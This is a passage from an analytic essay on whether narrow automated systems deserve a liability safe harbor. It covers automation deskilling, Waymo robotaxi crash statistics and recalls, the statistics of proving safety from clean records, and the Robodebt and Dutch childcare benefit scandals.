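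He also seems to have trusted the stall warning too little. According to research that BEA cites, including a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on the use and misuse of automation, people may ignore alarms that are rare and unreliable. In similar incidents, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant.

People learn how far to trust a system partly by seeing it fail. The Patriot officers who held their fire in 2003 had recently seen what their system could get wrong. The supervisors of a system that fails once in ten years have little chance to learn this way.

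### Measurements of lost skill

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

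In the earlier period, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the later period they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,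 found per examination did not change.

The drop was larger at clinics that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers, according to The Hospitalist. They took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are affected. The larger drop could also be partly a statistical artifact, because a clinic with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

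Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and reduced attention may explain the result better. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk himself suspects over-reliance. Zhou cites an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If they kept that habit on days without it, they would miss growths they could still recognize.

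The software does help while it is running. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients if they used AI in more than about 43% of examinations (6 ÷ 14). But these figures come from different groups of doctors, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate the benefit if using AI had already affected the doctors working without it.

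An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) summed up one possible reaction as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but countered that an unsupervised, biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A clinic that always has working software may reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill, but its doctors then become less able to notice what the software misses.

Evidence from other occupations is thinner. Scientific American reported in 2026 that studies had found similar losses among software engineers. It also cited a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills to AI, though the survey did not measure their skills.

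*Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, in The Decoder, describes randomized trials published in April 2026. The trials avoid the main weakness of the Polish study because they assigned AI at random. People solved math or reading problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone continued without it. Those who had lost the assistant solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to read, so these trials are better evidence of reduced effort than of fading skill. The researchers suggest that AI changes people's sense of how hard a task should feel.

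### Why flying became safer anyway

Airline flying has become far safer as it has become more automated, which is the strongest evidence against drawing broad conclusions from Flight 447. Better engines, weather forecasts and training also contributed, but automation prevents many errors that tired or distracted pilots would otherwise make.

The safety record is compatible with Bainbridge's argument because the number of accidents depends on both how many faults occur and how well crews handle them, as with the MAX. Suppose crews face 1,000 faults and fail to recover from 1% of them, resulting in ten accidents. If automation cuts the number of faults to 100 but crews now fail to recover from 5%, there are five accidents. Accidents have halved, even though each fault is five times as likely to end in one.

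A low accident rate can therefore hide how poorly prepared people are to take over, until faults become more frequent, for example because a new model has an unfamiliar flaw.

Airlines can also restore lost skills. From the summer of 2009, Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable speed readings in cruise, flying in the backup mode at high altitude and the approach to a stall. The BEA recommended that regulators require regular practice of this kind and add surprise to simulator scenarios, because pilots who know what is coming don't learn to cope with being startled. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, and she warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

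### Three ways to lose a backstop

Training helps only if the trained people still have their jobs and have time to act. Maersk employees kept cargo moving by hand after NotPetya, which they could not have done if the company had already dismissed them. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* warns that AI may reduce the value of individual expertise and erode organizations' capabilities. People who are paid to wait for a rare failure are an obvious target for savings, especially after several years without one. A regulator could require minimum staffing and training, but both cost money that the automation was supposed to save.

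Staffing and training are not enough when a system acts faster than people can respond. Patriot crews had seconds to decide, NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes, and the people who approve targets proposed by military software may spend very little time on each. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

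A system can also have better judgment than its supervisors. Bainbridge asked how a human monitor can know which of a computer's decisions to accept if a company uses the computer because human judgment isn't good enough. She called the monitor's task impossible. Supervisors of a superhuman narrow system would face this problem even if the system worked slowly and they had kept all their skills.

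## Driverless cars and how much a clean record can prove

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board can take over when the software fails. They are probably the best example for a defender of the safe harbor. They are narrow and autonomous, they rely on AI in a way that MCAS and the worms did not, and Waymo publishes how far they drive, which other robotaxi companies generally don't.

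Anyone who knows how many miles driverless cars have driven can work out how much their safety record proves. It proves a good deal about ordinary injuries but much less about deaths, because deaths are rarer.

### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

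| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row means Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Its advantage is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smaller for rear-end collisions (88 against 169), probably because a robotaxi can do little about the driver behind it.

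These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Federal rules made robotaxi companies report even light scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about a third of the crashes that injure someone. To make the data comparable, the researchers read the robotaxi reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

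Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

Part of the gap may come from where the cars drove. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no data on mileage by speed limit. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

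Studies using other methods found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a peer-reviewed comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and a later one that extended it to 56.7 million miles. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

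The insurance result weakens the case for a safe harbor, because a company whose cars seldom injure anyone would have few injuries to pay for under strict liability. The safe harbor is worth most to companies that expect to cause more harm or can't tell how much they will cause.

### Deaths, recalls and a freeway ban

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos since the start of 2025, and each crash began with another vehicle. In January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man, according to the *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second car then hit him and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident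 in Tempe Arizona*. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News.

Waymo's software has had faults that affected every car running it. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported in June that almost 4,000 cars could not reliably recognize construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. Several had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix.

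The problem came back in the fall. Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, CNN).

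Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for the closed-lane fault. It recalled them again the same day because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, and for now it is keeping the cars off freeways to address the closed-lane fault.

All of Waymo's comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles for a comparison. A regulator who relied on the surface-street record would have had little warning of the trouble with closed lanes, even though the cars, the company and the task were the same. On the other hand, the regulator and the company ended the freeway driving within days, before anyone was hurt, whereas the 737 MAX flew for 19 weeks after its first crash.

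### Uber, Cruise and the remote staff

Waymo's record covers only one company, which is still in business. It leaves out two crashes, mentioned by Teoh and colleagues, that led other companies to shut down their programs. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A safety driver was supervising the car, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. Her inattention is consistent with what Bainbridge wrote about people who have to watch a machine but rarely have to intervene.

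In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then dragged her as it tried to pull over, probably adding to her injuries. Cruise ended driverless operation that month.

Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would have reported to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had not released the mileage they needed. The impressive figures therefore describe only Waymo's cars, and the institute's researchers warn that the results may not apply to other companies or to the places Waymo expands to next. A legal safe harbor for all driverless cars would also cover any future company like Cruise.

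Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff for more information about their surroundings when they encounter something unusual. Waymo says this service helps it expand safely, and that an outside audit found its cars still count as autonomous. They do under the definition used here, since nobody approves each action. But the record reflects the software and the remote staff together, so it would not show how the same software performs without them. The federal crash data also do not distinguish between a remote worker who advises a car and one who steers it.

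### The rule of three

How much does it prove if something has never happened? Suppose that a failure has the same small probability *p* in each unit of exposure, such as a mile or a system-year, and that the units are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* units without a failure is then:

chance of a clean record = (1 − *p*)^*n*

A high value of *p* makes a long clean record unlikely. To find the 95% upper bound, look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

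(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and:

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a surgeon who has done 300 operations of one kind without a death can say, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below about 1%. This means that if the rate were above 1%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is close to 1%, or that there is a 95% probability that it is lower.

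Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, developers would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

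Ten years later Waymo has driven about that far, and at least two of the three fatal crashes fell within its 271.3 million miles. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash.) Waymo's observed rate is about a third of the human one, but drivers no better than average would have two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths.

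A defender could leave out the two deaths because other people caused them. The bound would then fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles, but a fair comparison would also have to leave out fatal crashes that human drivers were involved in but did not cause.

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. A safety record is informative about harms that a bad system would cause often, but catastrophes are almost always rare, even with bad systems.

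### A billion hours without failure

Software engineers had faced a more extreme form of the same difficulty decades earlier. Standards for some safety-critical systems, such as airliner flight controls, called for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted them to ask whether anyone could show that a program met it.

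Their answer, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), was largely no. Suppose that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and that nothing else is known about it, so that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is then:

chance of *s* more hours = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours, it has a 9% chance of running for 10,000 more and about one chance in a million of running for a billion more. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, somebody would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

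The program could still be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a requirement can be harder to demonstrate than to meet, and someone who argues from the record has to demonstrate that the program meets it.

### Fifty system-years without a catastrophe

There is no agreed count of the system-years behind the argument from the absence of catastrophes, because the count depends on which past systems belong in the reference class. Old medical and rocket software makes that question harder to settle. Suppose that ten superhuman narrow systems have each run for five years and none has caused a catastrophe.

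If ten systems have run for a combined 50 years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the catastrophe rate of 3/50, or 6% a year for each system. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the systems would need a combined 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years each.

The next table gives the chance of a clean record for three possible true rates.

| Clean system-years | Upper bound | If the true rate is 1% a year | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
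|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

In the first row, a clean record is likely at all three rates, so it is only weak evidence about which one is true. The probability of a clean record is 95% at a rate of 0.1% and 61% at a rate of 1%, a ratio of only about 1.6. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of about 61% and the higher rate about 39%.

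If companies eventually run 1,000 such systems, a rate of 1% would mean ten catastrophes a year, and a rate of 0.01% would mean one every ten years. Lawmakers might tolerate the lower rate but surely not the higher one, and the 50 system-years without a catastrophe are compatible with both.

A defender could count the thousands of trading programs and autopilots that have run for decades, which would raise the number far above 50. A clean record over 30,000 system-years would make the bound low, but a count that broad also includes the 737 MAX and perhaps NotPetya, so the record isn't clean at SB 53's thresholds. Restricting the count to highly capable AI systems removes those failures, but also most of the years. Near misses can supply some of the missing information if somebody records them.

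Driverless cars also provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. An ordinary car crash cannot kill 50 people, so even millions of crash-free trips barely test the risk of harm on that scale. A robotaxi fleet could plausibly reach that threshold only if many cars failed at once.

### Thousands of cars, one driver

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but Waymo's 4,488 cars are in some ways like a single driver, because they can all make the same mistake at once, as could the identical weapons Scharre described.

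Whether that matters depends on what triggers the failure. Each time a child runs out from behind a parked van, the car that encounters the child faces a separate test, so 100 million miles of driving provide 100 million miles of evidence about dangers like this. Other triggers, such as a faulty update, a regional outage or a break-in to the company's servers, reach the whole fleet at once.

Suppose that events of the second kind happen in some years and not in others, and that a fleet has gone five years without one that made it fail. That counts as five trials, whether the fleet has ten cars or 4,488, so the upper bound on the chance of such a failure is about 45% a year (0.55 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.05). Adding cars lowers the bound on ordinary crashes but not the bound on a shared failure, which would do more harm in a larger fleet.

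The same problem affects a combined count of narrow systems from different companies, because those systems may run on the same chips, cloud services or underlying AI models. Even programs that separate teams write for the same job can share weaknesses. Engineers sometimes run several such versions side by side so that one can outvote another's error. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this practice by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that it improves on a single version, but no agreement on how much.

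Software also changes. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its program, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no record. The company pools the versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for a useful comparison. Pooling is reasonable if new versions are at least as safe as old ones. Developers usually intend them to be, but a change meant as an improvement can make a system more dangerous, as happened when engineers expanded MCAS in 2016.

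Sharing software also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every car far faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in every human driver. Waymo had corrected one of the two November faults in every car before it filed the recall.

### When one event outweighs all the others

The calculations so far estimate how often harm occurs. Liability law and insurance also depend on how much the harm costs, and a clean record can mislead about that in a different way.

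Imagine a system that causes $1 million of damage in an ordinary year. Each year it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Its true average cost is:

$1 million + (1/1,000 × $100 billion) = $101 million a year

There is a 95% chance that the large loss does not happen in 50 years. If it doesn't, averaging the record gives a cost of $1 million a year, about a hundredth of the true figure, because most of the average cost comes from a loss that is not in the record.

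Losses with this pattern are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but so large that they account for much of the total. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, since one billionaire in a stadium can multiply the average wealth of everyone there. For heavy-tailed losses, the average over a short record is usually too low, and it jumps when the first very large loss occurs.

Narrow systems differ in how widely the damage from a single failure can vary. A car's speed and weight limit how much damage a single crash can do, so Waymo's average is a good guide for crashes that happen one at a time. A worm's damage depends on how many connected computers it can reach, and that number can vary by a factor of thousands. Johansmeyer considers projections of a $193 billion malware outbreak alarmist, partly because nothing since 1998 has come close. But if such an outbreak had a 1% chance each year,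 there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing none in 25 years.

The same reasoning doesn't show that huge losses are coming, because the record would look much the same if they were impossible. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the damage would spread and what could stop it, and a count of past losses doesn't show either.

### Evidence from design and testing

Many engineers would find these calculations, which use only the crash record, too pessimistic. Before putting a car on the road, developers analyze what could go wrong, test the parts and simulate dangerous situations, and the results are also evidence about its safety.

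Waymo makes this argument for its own cars. It approves each software version through a safety case, then uses the crash record to check that the process works. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what a Waymo would have done. The simulated Waymo avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulator can produce thousands of near-fatal situations in an afternoon, so revealing a fatal mistake doesn't take a fatal crash, as it does with human drivers.

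*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the same objection to Kalra and Paddock. Its writer and several colleagues had reworked the problem to ask how much confidence driving adds to what people already have. They found this approach more realistic, but strong claims remained hard to prove, and people's final confidence depended heavily on their initial confidence.

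In the example of 50 hypothetical system-years, suppose that a regulator has studied the designs and is 90% sure that the catastrophe rate is 0.01% a year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the designers missed something and the rate is 1%. A clean record is about 1.64 times as likely at the lower rate (99.5% against 61%). It therefore raises the odds in favor of the lower rate from 9:1 to roughly 15:1, and the regulator's confidence from 90% to 94%.

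Almost all of that confidence came from the design work. But the remaining 6% chance of a bad design contributes far more risk than the 94% chance of a good one, so averaging over both gives a rate of about 0.07% a year, seven times the rate the regulator thinks most likely. To get much closer to 0.01%, the regulator would need better reasons to trust the analysis or a much longer record.

Design evidence can be wrong, as Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS was. Waymo evaluates every release, but the closed-lane fault still reached its whole fleet twice. Design evidence is most convincing when people outside the company check its main assumptions and when a failure in use leads them to reopen the analysis.

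Demanding too much proof can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that modeled introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people versus waiting for much better ones, and found that introducing them early would prevent more harm. If the alternative is human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, a regulator can reasonably allow driverless cars on evidence well short of 95% confidence. Accepting weak evidence is harder to justify for a new system that replaces nothing dangerous, such as a program that breaks into networks better than any human hacker.

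Design evidence can therefore support lenient treatment for a particular driverless car. But that evidence consists of facts about the car's sensors, software and roads, and a regulator can't use them to judge a narrow trading program or hacking tool.

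## Automated benefit decisions: harm spread over many people

Narrow software can do moderate harm to each of several hundred thousand people over several years. Unlike a plane crash, this harm has no single date or place, so nobody sees all of it at once. Two governments have caused such harm while checking welfare payments. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for money they did not owe, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

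### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australians on income support receive less in fortnights when they earn more, and the law bases each payment on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office has employers' figures only for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services (DHS) tested a new use of these figures in 2015 and moved it online in September 2016. Its system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was too high for the benefit paid, and the person offered no other evidence, the system recorded a debt.

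Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The system averages her A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rate), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her for A$5,525, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

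DHS had reason to expect such errors. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure does not show how large the differences were.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, published its findings in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year before Robodebt, which sent out 20,000 notices a week. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the pilots, so DHS could expect to use averaging on most of the rest. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000.

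### The software's part and the officials' part

The software had bugs that sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name did not match. But the main problem was averaging, which officials had designed the software to do.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The Commission concluded that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet. To save money, DHS also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

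Automation still made the harm much larger. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of people "a key factor in the harm". DHS had used the same income data with manual processing during the pilots, so the unlawful method did not require automation, but DHS could hardly have applied it to 20,000 people a week without it.

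Robodebt was therefore a narrow autonomous system, at least in its online phase. Like MCAS, it followed fixed rules and was not AI in the usual sense.

### Three years to stop it

By January 2017, news reports had described many people with demonstrably false debts, and one described a young man's suicide. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then, but ministers defended it. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts. DHS employees had contributed heavily to his report.

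Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the department never had it finalized.

Two recipients ended the practice by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end her suit without a ruling. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, then advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and settled the second case, with a court declaration that agreed with the Solicitor-General's advice.

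Knight Capital's router lost about US$10 million a minute for 45 minutes. Over 38 months, Robodebt produced A$1.751 billion of debts that the government later canceled or refunded, an average of roughly A$1,000 a minute. Knight was losing its own money and wanted to stop, whereas the Australian government had counted on the scheme for savings.

The victims got their payments back before they got much compensation for anything else. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose if sued for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money it had no right to. Such a claim does not require proof of carelessness, and the government soon announced refunds. The first settlement of a class action paid out about A$112 million in 2022.

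Recipients then reopened the case because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that their lawyers lacked in 2020. As with Boeing, much of the evidence of fault had stayed in the defendant's files until a public inquiry obtained it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs, without admitting liability. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) allows up to A$50,000 for a personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Some people close to recipients who died can also claim if a debt contributed to the death. The court approved the settlement in June 2026, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

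### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the model was self-learning, meaning it could adjust how it worked based on experience. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

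The model selected parents for additional checks by a civil servant, and officials decided whether those parents had committed fraud and how much they owed. Officials often demanded a full year's benefits back over a small error such as a missing signature. They also cut off whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency, which required no risk score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) overstates the model's role by attributing the false accusations to it. Removing the citizenship input would have made the selection fairer, but the selected parents would have faced the same harsh demands.

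The number of families harmed is uncertain. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025. According to Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch senate, recognized victims each received at least €30,000, with an average of about €40,400 and a total of just over €1.7 billion. Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 parents. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites reporting, based on internal documents and seven sources, that at least 20,000 of those paid were not really victims. If so, the scandal harmed about half of the families paid.

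Authorities also took more than a thousand of the affected parents' children into care. That count does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The government had promised to review every removal, but in September 2026 the review was on hold, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

Some parents had received repayment demands by 2012, and it took about seven years to end the worst practices. Affected families and their lawyers kept fighting, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed what the tax authority had done. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, abandoned the strict reading of the law that had supported full repayment. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

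Compensation for additional damage is still far from complete. One foundation settles about 300 claims a month but would need to settle at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a ruling published on 25 November that makes the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children. Other children may now bring similar claims.

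A defender of the safe harbor can argue that neither scandal counts as a narrow-AI catastrophe. Robodebt was not AI, although it operated autonomously. The Dutch model is closer to what people now mean by AI, but officials decided what happened to the parents it selected.

### Whether spread-out harm can be a catastrophe

One reason to count such harm is its size. Robodebt's victims got back A$746 million, or about US$485 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout* (2025), which is slightly more than Knight Capital lost. Another is that liability law exists to compensate people for their own losses. Someone made to pay A$2,000 they didn't owe has the same claim whether the government did this to one person or 381,000.

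Harm can be harder to stop when it is spread over many people. Few people will hire a lawyer over A$2,000, and a tribunal that corrects one debt at a time may leave in place the method that produced it. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

Refunds can repair only part of the harm from the two scandals, which weakens the objection that a government can return money but nobody can undo a plane crash. Reuters reports that the Royal Commission linked Robodebt to multiple suicides, and compensation cannot give a child back the years spent in foster care.

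Another explanation is that policy was the main cause of the harm. This is persuasive for the Dutch case, where officials could have treated parents just as harshly if they had selected them differently. It is less persuasive for Robodebt, because the policy included removing staff from the process, and that was why the system could reach so many people.

The most serious objection is to the word "catastrophe", which normally means something sudden or irreversible. If small harms can add up to a catastrophe over any length of time, almost any widely used product will eventually qualify, including cars and common medicines. A possible answer is to add up only harms with a common cause. Car crashes mostly have separate causes, but Robodebt's averaged debts all came from one rule, and the government could have prevented them all by dropping it.

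### One incident or hundreds of thousands

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a "single incident". The statute was not written for benefit systems, but applying it to Robodebt shows how much the definition of an incident matters. Robodebt would fall far below the threshold if each debt notice were a separate incident, but if the whole scheme were one incident, the result would depend on which sums were counted.

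| What counts as the loss | Australian dollars | US dollars | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's average refund | about 2,000 | about 1,300 | No |
| All money refunded | 746 million | about 485 million | No |
| Refunds plus both compensation payments | 1.33 billion | about 870 million | No |
| All debts refunded or canceled | 1.751 billion | about 1.14 billion | Yes |
| Government's total cost, as given by Reuters | 2.4 billion | about 1.56 billion | Yes |

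The last two rows include debts that people never paid. A demand for money can cause distress, but it isn't a financial loss of the same amount. Robodebt therefore passes the billion-dollar mark only if the entire scheme is counted as one incident and at least some of the unpaid debts count as losses. If both compensation payments count too, about a fifth of the unpaid debts would be enough.

SB 53's other threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Robodebt may have met it if the scheme counts as one incident and psychiatric illness counts as a serious injury, but the assessments that could show how many people were injured will take years.

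Robodebt could make premise 2 false if all the harm from one faulty rule counts as a single incident. If an incident has to be a single event, Robodebt would not be a counterexample even with ten times as many victims. Even under the broader definition, a threshold of $1 billion in any 12 months would exclude the scheme, because the canceled and refunded debts averaged about US$360 million a year.

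The same wording would matter in a safe harbor, because Aguirre wants some developers to show that the risk of major harm is limited. If the law defines major harm by single events, a company selling benefit software could meet the condition by showing that each mistake is small. A legislator could instead require the company to add up all the errors one faulty rule or model might cause. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended measures that might help stop such errors sooner, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them.

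### Recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms, which select the posts and videos people see on social media, are a larger and more disputed candidate for a narrow-AI catastrophe. They are narrow, nobody approves each selection, and they reach billions of people. Critics blame them for addiction, depression and political hostility. But unlike with Robodebt, there are no records of who lost what, and researchers have to separate the algorithms' effects from everything else in users' lives.

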